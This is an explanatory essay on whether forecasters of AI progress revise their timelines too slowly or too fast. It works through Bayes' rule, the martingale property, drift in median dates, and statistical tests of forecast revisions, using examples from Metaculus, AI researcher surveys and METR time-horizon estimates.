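# Do forecasters of AI progress update too slowly or too fast?

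## What it means to update too slowly or too fast

Forecasts of AI progress are estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability, or how likely it is to do so by a given date. AI researchers, experienced forecasters and others who publish their own estimates have made them for years. Most attention goes to the date of roughly human-level AI, which people define in different ways. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

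These forecasts have moved by more than a decade within a few years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) pooled the answers of AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and found an even chance of HLMI by 2047. The same question had produced 2060 in 2022 and 2061 in 2016. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a four-part test that includes robotics. Its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

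Some people think forecasters update too slowly. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that forecasts only seven weeks old already felt much too conservative. Others think forecasters overreact, at least in part. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes expectations that have swung back and forth since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology. They sank in late 2025 while a composite of 40 benchmarks was rising as fast as it ever had, then recovered within two months. Still others think the updates are reasonable. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, thinks the experts are plainly responding to evidence, even though they still disagree. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models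 mostly drafted and staff checked, find the move towards earlier dates more credible because surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models all share it. That argument seems weaker than it looks, because the people behind those methods follow the same news and often read each other, so a shared overreaction would also produce agreement.

### Forecasts of events and forecasts of dates

A probability forecast assigns a number to a claim, such as a 20% chance that an AI system will pass a demanding test by the end of next year. Philosophers call this partial belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* lists how beliefs should respond to new evidence among the field's central questions. If the system does pass the test, that alone doesn't make the 20% forecast a mistake, because things with a 20% chance happen one time in five.

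A forecast of when something will happen gives a probability for each year. Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and its spread shows how unsure the forecaster is. Ord gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasting AI that at least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's single likeliest year was 2028, but with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and 80% of the probability lay between 2027 and some year after 2050. "AGI in 2030" is a poor summary of this forecast, which gave even odds that 2030 would pass without such a system.

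Survey researchers have to build such distributions from a few answers. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them, and averaged the curves. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023, the first group's 50% point was 17 years away and the second group's was 34, a bigger gap than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The difference in wording doesn't explain that shift, because both surveys combined the two wordings and even the second group's 34 years was below the combined 2022 figure of 37. But the size of the wording effect is a good reason to reserve the term *forecast revision* for a change between two successive forecasts of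 the same thing by the same person or group.

### Bayes' rule and the size of a revision

Under Bayes' rule, how much a forecaster should revise a forecast depends on how confident they were beforehand and how much more likely the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Take the forecaster with the 20% belief. A laboratory now publishes a result that is three times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false: a 60% chance of seeing it in the first case, say, and 20% in the second. Imagine 100 situations like this one. In 20 of them the claim is true, and the result appears in 12 of those. In the other 80 the claim is false, and the result appears in 16. So the forecaster, having seen the result, is in one of 28 situations, and the claim is true in 12 of them. The new belief should be 12/28, or about 43%. As a formula:

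P(claim | result) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

The calculation is quicker in odds. A 20% belief is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 4, which is 43% again. Only the ratio of the two chances matters, so 6% and 2% would have given the same answer.

*Underreaction* is revising a forecast in the right direction but by less than the evidence warrants. A forecaster who moves from 20% to 28% has underreacted, because that move would be correct for a result only about 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. *Overreaction* is revising by more than the evidence warrants, so that later revisions tend to reverse it. A move from 20% to 65% would be correct only if the same result were more than seven times as likely if the claim is true.

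Evidence that was equally likely either way has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change a forecast, however impressive it is. Wiblin applies this to the length of tasks that AI models can handle, which had been doubling every four months. He saw this as remarkable but had already expected it, so it gave him no reason to revise his forecast. The arrival of useful AI agents did, because it came a year or so earlier than he would have guessed. Conversely, OpenAI's GPT-5 was on the existing trend in 2025, but much of the public took it for a flop. Anyone who pushed back their AGI forecast because of that disappointment alone was probably reacting to very little evidence.

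In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the correct belief. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, started people at 50% and gave them a signal of known reliability. If the signal is right 60% of the time, the correct new belief is 60%, and the experimenter can measure how far a person's answer falls below or above that. Outside the laboratory, they note, researchers often can observe neither people's beliefs nor the correct ones. AI forecasters do publish their beliefs, but nobody knows how much a jump on a coding benchmark, for example, should change them, and informed people disagree widely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points to Eli Lifland, another co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for multi-decade timelines. A crucial difference between them is how much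 they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI, more than how fast they expect scores to rise. On Erdil's view, a big jump in scores calls for a small revision. Someone with Lifland's view will see that as underreaction, and the jump itself cannot show which of them is right.

### Anchoring

Anchoring means staying too close to a starting number, such as one's own earlier forecast or a figure shown in the question. It is one possible cause of underreaction. Correct updating is easy to mistake for anchoring, because Bayes' rule also ties the new belief to the old one. A forecaster who began at 50% and saw the same laboratory result should go to 75%, while one who began at 20% should go only to 43%. The second forecaster isn't anchoring, because the reasons behind the earlier view still count.

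Forecasters err when they give a number more weight than the evidence behind it deserves. A rough check is whether they would have made a different forecast if they had seen a different, equally arbitrary number.

Forecasters may have stayed too close to a starting number in a survey that Epoch AI analysed, in which 421 people forecast AI developments for 2025. The form gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure that was several months old. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI suspects that the stale figure lowered some forecasts, but that error cannot explain most of the miss. The up-to-date total was around $6.4 billion, and many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to $19.2 billion at most, but it grew about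 4.8-fold. Some respondents used an outdated score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and the median forecast there was still too high. Also, someone who mistakes an old figure for a current one has bad data, which isn't quite the same as staying too close to a starting number.

### Wrong forecasts and wrong revisions

*Forecast error* is the gap between a forecast and what happened. It can come from a poor starting forecast, a poor revision, or bad luck, and one cannot tell which from the error alone.

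Suppose a forecaster gives a breakthrough a 2% chance of happening this year, sees evidence that is three times as likely if the breakthrough is coming as if it is not, and raises the forecast to 6%. If the breakthrough then happens, the final forecast was off by 94 percentage points, even though the forecaster updated by the right amount. The initial 2% may have been careless, or it may have been a fair reading of what was known, and an unlikely event occurred. A colleague who moved from 2% to 60% on the same evidence would look far better afterwards, but would have updated too much, treating the evidence as more than seventy times as likely if the breakthrough was coming.

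The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts, has the same limitation when there are few outcomes to score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters average it over many questions. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The table gives the Brier scores for the three responses to the laboratory result.

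| New belief, starting from 20% | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Average over many such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% (underreaction) | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.267 |
| 43% (Bayes' rule) | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.245 |
| 65% (overreaction) | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.294 |

On any single question, a forecaster who updates either too little or too much will score better than one who updates correctly. Correct updating scores best only on average, and it takes a fair number of questions to detect the difference. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Researchers therefore also look for faults in the pattern of revisions itself. For instance, they use the martingale property, the rule that a rational probability today equals the average of the probabilities one expects to hold later.

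Cotra's case combines a poor initial forecast with a large revision, and the two are hard to separate. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures AI models by their *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, here 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon for software tasks was about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. In February METR tested a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated its horizon at roughly 14.5 hours, which it lowered to about 12 in early March after correcting a bug in its modelling. Cotra raised the end-of-year guess to over 100 hours.

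Part of that jump had little to do with February. Cotra had relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which fitted the period from 2019 to 2025. Data available in January already showed faster growth. The trend since 2024 implied about 43 hours, and the pace of 2025 alone implied 54. Cotra concluded that the median should have been higher to begin with, so some of the revision corrected an earlier mistake. It is harder to say whether the rest was the right size. The 95% confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which makes the 12-hour figure weak evidence on its own. But Cotra also considered that the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least once and that AI agents had written a browser and a C compiler. Someone who saw only the two forecasts, 24 hours and then more than 100, could not tell whether the change was a wild overreaction or a late correction.

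The SWE-bench forecast is a plausible example of a miss caused by bad luck. The median respondent expected a top score of 88%, but the actual top score at the end of the year was 80.9%. Epoch AI reviewed respondents' reasons and found them broadly right. It could not fully explain the shortfall, and it advised forecasters as a group not to change their views much because of it.

### Whose forecasts

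The evidence on how people revise their forecasts comes from four main groups, each with its own weakness. AI researchers know the technology but have no particular training in forecasting. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, after smaller rounds in 2016 and 2022. Each round drew a new sample, so the surveys show how the group's view changed but not how individuals revised their forecasts.

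Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. That skill may not carry over to a technology without precedent. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave advanced AI a 50% chance of existing by 2060. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared the answers that the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public gave to one question, asked twice, nine months apart.

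Metaculus users are self-selected, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI. The site combines their forecasts into a community prediction, which changes both when people revise their forecasts and when different people take part.

Some individuals also publish their timelines and revisit them. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland work, intends to do so regularly, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks people individually so that a change in who is forecasting isn't mistaken for a change of mind. The same post warns that individuals often define AGI differently from one forecast to the next, so some apparent revisions are only changes in definition.

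## When revisions in one direction are rational

In May 2022, Metaculus users sharply brought forward their forecast for a weak form of AGI in response to Gato, a single Google DeepMind model that could both handle language and play games. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is dangerous, thought the change came embarrassingly late. Yudkowsky wrote that someone who is even a slightly better Bayesian spends a lifetime watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", while the better Bayesian's own beliefs follow a random walk. Jotto999 (2022) quoted the remark in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* and objected that Yudkowsky had no scored forecasts to compare with those on Metaculus.

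In the comments under Jotto999's post, people disagreed about whether Gato was news. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the Metaculus forecast should have moved sooner, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. David Johnston, who was forecasting on that question, had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game-playing in one system. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026.

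The following year, *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) defended forecasters in general against Yudkowsky's charge. Lewis argued that good forecasts often move gradually in one direction for months, and that an onlooker can often predict the direction. Lewis and Yudkowsky accept the same rule of probability but disagree about what it implies.

### The martingale property

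The rule, called the martingale property, is that today's probability must equal the average of the possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. For example, the forecaster who started at 20% was waiting for a laboratory result. In 28 of 100 such situations, the result appears and the forecaster's probability rises to 43%. In the other 72, it doesn't appear, and the probability falls to 11% because the claim is true in only 8 of them. The weighted average is 0.28 × 42.9% + 0.72 × 11.1% = 20%, the same as the starting probability.

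For any claim H and any possible evidence E:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The first term on the right is the chance that H is true and E appears, and the second is the chance that H is true and E doesn't appear. Together they cover every way for H to be true, so they add up to P(H). It follows, as Yudkowsky (2007) points out in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, that someone who thinks they will probably see weak evidence in one direction must also allow a small chance of strong evidence in the other.

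So the forecaster at 20% can be 72% sure of moving down and still be rational, but they should not expect their forecast to change on average. If they expected to move to 43% with the result and 18% without it, the probability-weighted average would be 25%, so their forecast should already be 25%.

Joe Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives the extreme case of a reader who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. The reader should be 99% sure that the newspaper will raise their confidence by one percentage point. They shouldn't move to 100% in advance, because there is a 1% chance that their confidence will drop to zero.

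The martingale property also limits the chance that forecasters can rationally give to a large rise in their own probability. Carlsmith says nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability will ever grow x-fold. For example, a forecaster at 5% might see a 60% chance of reaching 10%. Even if their probability fell to zero in every other case, the average would be 6%, so the 5% was too low.

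Carlsmith thinks people break the rule when a development feels unreal until it arrives. In 2023, Carlsmith imagined someone 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, would be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, so their probability should already be 42%. If they say 10% because nothing frightening has happened yet, they can already predict that they will probably revise it upward.

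Yudkowsky's complaint is strongest when read this way. In an earlier essay on AI timelines, he described learning about a subject and realising that almost any specific fact would have moved his view in the same direction. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* shows that this applies the martingale property rather than breaking it. Anyone who can foresee such a shift should change their estimate now, unless the rare contrary facts would move it back much further. One reader's example is a project schedule. Most people would agree that some setback is likely, yet they plan as if there will be none and then revise the finishing date every time one occurs.

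The argument is wrong about the random walk, at least if the term means that steps up and down are equally likely. Such a walk is only one kind of martingale. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* had already listed "you can't predict that you'll update in a particular direction" as an error in 2019.

There are also doubts about the rule itself. It assumes that people trust their later beliefs, and Carlsmith points out that someone with a flying phobia shouldn't adopt today the fear they expect to feel on the plane. The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that a rational person can expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction on average when evidence is ambiguous, meaning hard to interpret. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes this. Much evidence about AI is ambiguous in that sense, so the dispute matters for AI forecasting, but the tests that researchers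 apply to forecasts assume the standard rule.

### Why good forecasts drift

Lewis thinks it is normal for forecasts to drift in one direction whenever forecasters expect to know more later and are not at 50% now. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of re-election as French president. Someone who agreed should have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron, since most of what they already knew did. Lewis supposes that good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. For the average revised forecast to stay at 60%, good news must be twice as likely as bad. If good news keeps coming, the forecast rises a little each time.

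Rational people can expect their estimates to drift away from the outcome they now think likely, because the direction of drift depends on which facts come to light first. Carlsmith shows this with an example from Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river, with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign after one mile telling them so. They should be 80% sure that no sign will appear and that their estimate will rise to 10%, even though they will probably survive.

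### A constant risk

Many AI forecasts give the probability that something will happen by a deadline. That probability should fall as time passes without the event, even if forecasters learn nothing else. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within 20 years, and the risk is the same every year until it happens. The chance that it doesn't happen in a given year is the twentieth root of 0.5, or 96.6%, so the chance that it does is 3.4%.

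After one quiet year, 19 years remain before the deadline. The chance that the event happens in that time is 1 − 0.966¹⁹, or 48.2%. The forecaster could be 96.6% sure of this small downward revision. Starting at 48.2% would still have been wrong, because there was a 3.4% chance that the event would happen and send the probability to 100%:

0.966 × 48.2% + 0.034 × 100% = 50%

| Quiet years so far | Chance of arrival by the original deadline | Median arrival, in years from the first forecast |
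|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20 |
| 1 | 48.2% | 21 |
| 5 | 40.5% | 25 |
| 10 | 29.3% | 30 |
| 15 | 15.9% | 35 |
| 19 | 3.4% | 39 |

A forecaster who made one rational revision a year would have about a 52% chance of revising downward 19 times in a row.

### What happens to a median date

In the same example, each quiet year moves the median arrival date one year later. The risk hasn't changed, so the event still has a 50% chance of happening within the next 20 years.

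The median is therefore not a martingale, although probabilities and means are. It starts at year 20. A year later, there is a 96.6% chance that the event has not happened and the median has moved to year 21. Otherwise, the event has happened, on average about half a year in. So the expected next median is 0.966 × 21 + 0.034 × 0.5, or about year 20.3, which is later than the original 20. The mean arrival date starts at year 28.9, and its expected value a year later is still 28.9.

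The slip is exactly one year only when the forecaster knows the risk and the risk is constant. A forecaster who is unsure of the yearly risk will take a year without the event as a sign that the risk is low, and should move the median later by more than a year. One who expects the risk to rise as AI improves should move it by less. Someone almost certain that the event will come between years 18 and 22 would barely move the median until about year 18. But whatever the forecast, simply learning that the event hasn't happened yet can't make the median earlier, because it only rules out the earliest dates.

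The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 to 2033 in six years, against this drift toward later dates. Forecasters must have received news, changed their model of how AI develops, or been replaced by forecasters with different views. An unchanged median can also reflect a revision. With a constant risk, someone who still answers "2046" after five years has in effect moved their forecast five years earlier than the passage of time alone would have put it.

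A forecaster who makes no mistake can also be more likely to move to an earlier date than to a later one. Lewis notes that forecasts of when something will happen usually have a long tail of late dates, so evidence will often pull the mean towards the most likely date and occasionally push it much later. For instance, suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that current methods are enough and AGI arrives in 2036, and a 40% chance that it needs a new idea and arrives in 2066. The mean is 2048. There is a 75% chance that results over the next few years will look good for current methods and raise the 60% to 70%, which brings the mean forward to 2045. There is a 25% chance that they will look bad and lower it to 30%, which pushes the mean back to 2057.

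Carlsmith's limit gives a rough idea of how surprising the Metaculus shift should have been. A forecaster in 2020 with a median of 2070 who assumed a constant yearly risk would have given AGI about a 16% chance of arriving by 2033. By February 2026 the community prediction put that chance at 50%, about three times as high. A rational forecaster would have given such a rise at most a one-in-three chance. This counts somewhat against the 2020 forecasts, but one-in-three events are common. The calculation also treats a changing crowd as one person, and a different assumption about the yearly risk would change the answer.

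### Hindsight and foresight

Even perfect revisions move toward the right answer on average, so they look predictable to people who already know it. In the laboratory example, the forecaster starts at 20% and expects, on average, to be at 20% afterwards. If the claim is true, the result appears 60% of the time, and the average new belief is 0.6 × 42.9% + 0.4 × 11.1%, or 30%. If the claim is false, the average is 17%. The forecaster can't use these averages to revise in advance, because they don't know whether the claim is true.

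*The Principle of Predicted Improvement* sets out a general version, which Mark Sellke proved. People should expect relevant evidence to raise the probability they give to whichever hypothesis is true, even though they can't expect it to raise the probability of any particular hypothesis. A comment there quantifies the drift for a belief that moves up or down one percentage point at a time, with equal chances, until it reaches 0% or 100%. Among beliefs that end at 100%, a belief at 20% goes up next 52.5% of the time, and a belief at 5% goes up 60% of the time.

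AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so anyone who reads their old forecasts today is looking at a selection of this kind. The revisions towards earlier dates seem obvious now, but they would seem fairly obvious even if each had been the right size.

An observer who is already convinced of an outcome can likewise expect other people's forecasts to move toward it before it happens. If Yudkowsky was confident in 2016 that AGI would come early, and was right, then he should have expected Metaculus users to drift that way. They could still have been updating correctly from a less accurate starting point. The drift counts against their updating only if it was predictable from what they themselves knew and believed, so Kokotajlo and Johnston's disagreement about Gato matters more than the size of the jump.

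For the same reason, forecasters who notice that they have moved their forecasts earlier five times in a row shouldn't simply extrapolate, though people sometimes tell them to "just update all the way". A commenter on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* warns that gradual updates may already have overshot, in which case jumping to the apparent endpoint would take the forecaster further from the truth.

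### Steady movement as evidence of sluggishness

Forecasters who move steadily in one direction may still be updating too slowly. A commenter on Lewis's post accepted that a rational forecast needn't follow a random walk, but argued that steady movement is still evidence of sluggishness, because forecasters who absorb each piece of news a little at a time produce it more often than good ones do. The commenter guessed that the pattern on Metaculus was about twice as likely if users were sluggish, and admitted that the figure was made up. On that guess, someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the users were sluggish should raise it to 67%, and someone who started at 30% should go to 46%.

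This seems right to me as a matter of logic, though the ratio must vary a great deal with the question.

A steady fall in the forecast probability that something will happen by a deadline is weak evidence that forecasters update too slowly, because the probability should fall anyway as time passes without the event. A steady move towards earlier AGI dates is somewhat better evidence, since time passing without AGI should make the forecast dates later.

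The way a platform combines forecasts can also make the combined forecast move repeatedly in one direction. When a Metaculus forecast fell almost every day, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that old predictions stayed in the average while new forecasters gradually pulled it down. In that case, the combined forecast updates slowly even if everyone who revises their prediction does so correctly.

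More questions would help show whether forecasters update too slowly, provided the questions are independent. If a steady trend on one question is twice as likely when forecasters update too slowly as when they update rationally, steady trends on five independent questions are 32 times as likely. Five questions about AGI provide much weaker evidence, because the same few surprises move the forecasts on all of them.

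*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested whether a rise in the forecast one day made a rise the next day more likely, using about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Under the martingale property, one day's change should not help predict the average change the next day. Overall, a rise tended to come before a fall, probably because forecasts with few contributors are noisy. The questions with the most predictions showed slight momentum, with a day-to-day correlation of perhaps 0.1 that disappeared after two days. This suggests that slow updating over a few days is not a large problem on ordinary questions, but the test could not detect forecasters who take two years to absorb a change in the pace of AI.

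Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, is a more direct check. Lewis notes that events given 80% should happen about 80% of the time, whether the 80% was a first forecast or a tenth. Sluggish forecasters would start out well calibrated and become more underconfident with each revision, so that events they had raised to 80% happened, say, 90% of the time. Lewis guesses that weaker forecasters more often have the opposite faults, overconfidence and too much weight on recent news. Both the calibration check and the excess movement test, which compares how much forecasts move with how much certainty they gain, need many resolved questions.

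## Statistical tests of forecast revisions

Economists and psychologists have developed several tests of forecast revisions. They designed most of them for quantities like inflation, whose true value becomes known every few months, or for political events that resolve within a year. Each test looks for a pattern in the revisions that the forecaster could have used to forecast better, so the researcher doesn't need to know how much a piece of news should have mattered.

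### Correlation between successive revisions

The simplest test needs only a series of forecasts of one fixed event by the same forecaster. For instance, *Rational expectations and fixed event forecasts*, a Bank of England study of UK inflation, had seven such events, with about 23 monthly forecasts of each. The researcher subtracts each forecast from the next one to get the revisions, and then computes the correlation between each revision and the one before it:

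revision now = F(now) − F(last time)

correlation of (revision now) with (revision last time)

For a rational forecaster, the correlation between successive forecast revisions should be zero, by the martingale property. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called forecasts that pass this test "weakly efficient". The condition is weak because it considers only the forecaster's own earlier forecasts.

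A positive correlation between successive revisions suggests underreaction, and a negative one suggests overreaction. If a forecaster absorbs half of each month's news at once and the other half a month later, successive revisions have a correlation of 0.5, because each piece of news moves two of them in the same direction. If a forecaster revises by one and a half times what the news warrants and reverses the excess a month later, the correlation is −0.3.

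Nordhaus ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. An earlier paper, *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984), also found that forecasters processed shocks slowly, which would fit a dislike of large, rapid changes. If they disliked such changes, some may have already believed the new number but moved their published forecasts towards it in steps to avoid looking inconsistent.

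Random noise in reported forecasts can look like overreaction. If someone enters 35% when they meant 30%, that raises one revision by five points and lowers the next by five. When the noise in each report has the same variance as the genuine revisions, the correlation between successive revisions is −1/3 even if nobody overreacted.

The test also depends on timing. If forecasters overreact and take six months to notice, the correlation between one month's revision and the next may be close to zero. The test is also less reliable for probabilities, because they move much less near 0% and 100% than in the middle. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, simulated perfectly rational forecasters and found that the ordinary version of the test wrongly rejected their rationality 67% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. A version that allows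 for the uneven variance mostly fixes this.

Many forecasters revise their forecast of any one event too rarely to give a reliable estimate of the correlation between revisions. *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) showed that pooling revisions across events gives a more powerful test. Pooling works best when the events are mostly unrelated.

### Regressing the error on the latest revision

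Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a test that brings in the outcome. It takes two successive forecasts and the eventual result, and fits a straight line through many such cases:

outcome − F(now) = a + b × (F(now) − F(last time)) + residual

The left side is the forecast error, and the bracketed term on the right is the latest revision. If the forecaster is rational, b is zero. If b is positive, outcomes tend to land further in the direction of the revision than the new forecast did, so the forecaster underreacted. If b is negative, the forecaster overreacted.

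The size of b also measures how much too small or too large a revision was. Suppose a is zero and a forecaster raises a forecast by 10 points. If b is 0.5, the outcome will on average be 5 points higher than the new forecast, so the right revision was 15 points. If b is −0.2, the right revision was 8 points. An advantage over the correlation test is that the result doesn't depend on how long the forecaster would have taken to correct the mistake.

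Coibion and Gorodnichenko found pervasive signs of information rigidity in US and international data from professional forecasters and others. A group's average forecast can adjust slowly even when every member is rational, because each member has seen only part of the evidence, so this finding is not in itself evidence that individuals update too slowly.

In one example, many forecasters predict an AI model's score on a new benchmark, and all start at 50. Each then runs a private trial that is as reliable as the initial guess, so each correctly moves halfway from 50 to their own result. The results vary but average 70, which is the true score, so the revised forecasts average 60. The group has moved 10 points and is still 10 points short, so b for the group is 1.

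Every forecaster responded correctly to their own trial. A forecaster whose trial gave 80 was right to say 65 because, over many such benchmarks, the true score averages 65 when a trial gives 80. If the forecasters had pooled their trials, the errors would have cancelled out and they could all have said 70. The table shows what happens in this example if everyone revises their forecast too little or too much.

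| How far each person moves towards their own trial result | b for individuals | b for the group average |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (underreaction) | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 50% (Bayes' rule) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60% (overreaction) | −0.17 | 0.67 |
| 75% (strong overreaction) | −0.33 | 0.33 |

In the last two rows, every individual overreacts but the group underreacts. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) found this combination in real forecasts. It used 22 series from two panels of professional forecasters, each with about 40 contributors at a time. The consensus b was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and the individual b was negative in 14. For nominal GDP, for example, b was 0.56 for the consensus and −0.22 for individuals.

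The pattern wasn't universal, since individuals underreacted when they forecast unemployment and short-term interest rates. The 22 series also aren't 22 separate findings, because some are different measures of inflation or closely related interest rates. But the result is a good reason not to infer much about individuals from a slow-moving survey median or Metaculus community prediction.

Noise produces a false sign of overreaction here too, because an accidentally high report raises the revision and lowers the error. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing errors at one forecast horizon with revisions at another, where a single slip can't affect both, and still found overreaction. Permanent optimists look like evidence of underreaction when a researcher pools them with everyone else, because they keep revising downward after bad news but still end up too high. Fitting a separate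 line for each forecaster removes this effect. When Bordalo and colleagues did that, the median forecaster's b was negative in 17 of the 22 series.

### Movement and uncertainty reduction

Augenblick and Rabin start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should also be becoming more certain. Their test uses a series of probabilities for a yes-or-no question. Movement is the sum of the squared changes. Uncertainty at any point is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%, and uncertainty reduction is how much that quantity has fallen:

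movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (p_T − p_T₋₁)²

uncertainty reduction = p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)

For a rational forecaster, the two are equal on average. *Excess movement* is any systematic surplus of the first over the second.

In their example, someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and reports the probability that both will be heads. The probability starts at 25%, then rises to 50% if the first toss is heads or falls to 0% if it is tails.

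| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. The initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, also 3/16, and it falls to zero by the end. Only the average movement has to equal this reduction in uncertainty, and none of the four sequences has movement of exactly 3/16.

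When a probability goes from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − q). For a rational forecaster, q equals p on average, so this difference averages zero. It is positive when a probability below 50% rises or one above 50% falls. In effect, the test checks whether forecasters move back towards 50% more often than they should.

Researchers can also divide total movement by total uncertainty reduction. A ratio of 1.2 means forecasts moved 20% more than the gain in certainty justifies. Ratios above 1 can come from overreacting to news or from giving too little weight to one's earlier view, and the ratio alone doesn't distinguish them. People who overreact become too certain, whereas people who underweight their earlier view keep revising their forecasts without becoming certain enough. Ratios below 1 are ambiguous in the same way.

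Augenblick and Rabin's test doesn't depend on how often people report. It can also be used on unresolved questions, because the researcher can subtract the remaining uncertainty. It is better than the correlation test at detecting common biases. In simulations of 100 questions with forecasters who treated each signal as 20% stronger than it was, it detected the bias 62% of the time, against 14% for the correlation test. With 10 questions, it detected the bias only 10% of the time, not far above its 5% rate of false alarms.

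Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is that total movement across all questions should be at least 3. A question that starts at 50% and resolves should produce movement of 0.25 on average, so reaching 3 takes about 12 such questions, or about 34 that start at 10%.

The test has several limitations. A forecaster who always goes from 50% to 75%, whatever happens, will pass because (2p − 1) is zero at 50%. Very small movement on a single question also doesn't prove that a forecaster updates too slowly. If a forecaster starts at 50% and 19 years pass without the event under a constant risk, movement is only about 0.012 while uncertainty falls by 0.217. Yet every revision was correct, and this was the most likely course of events. Noise in the reports also adds twice its variance to movement at every revision. If reports are typically off by five percentage points, 20 revisions add 0.1, which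 is a lot when expected movement is 0.25.

### Why the movement test fails for expected dates

Augenblick and Rabin prove that this test can't be run on expected AGI dates alone, because for any series of expected values, however volatile, there is some situation in which a rational person would very probably produce it. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which gives a scale for judging whether a move is large, but dates have no such limits. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance that AGI will arrive a thousand years later than otherwise expected, and then raises it to 2%, moves the mean date by 10 years.

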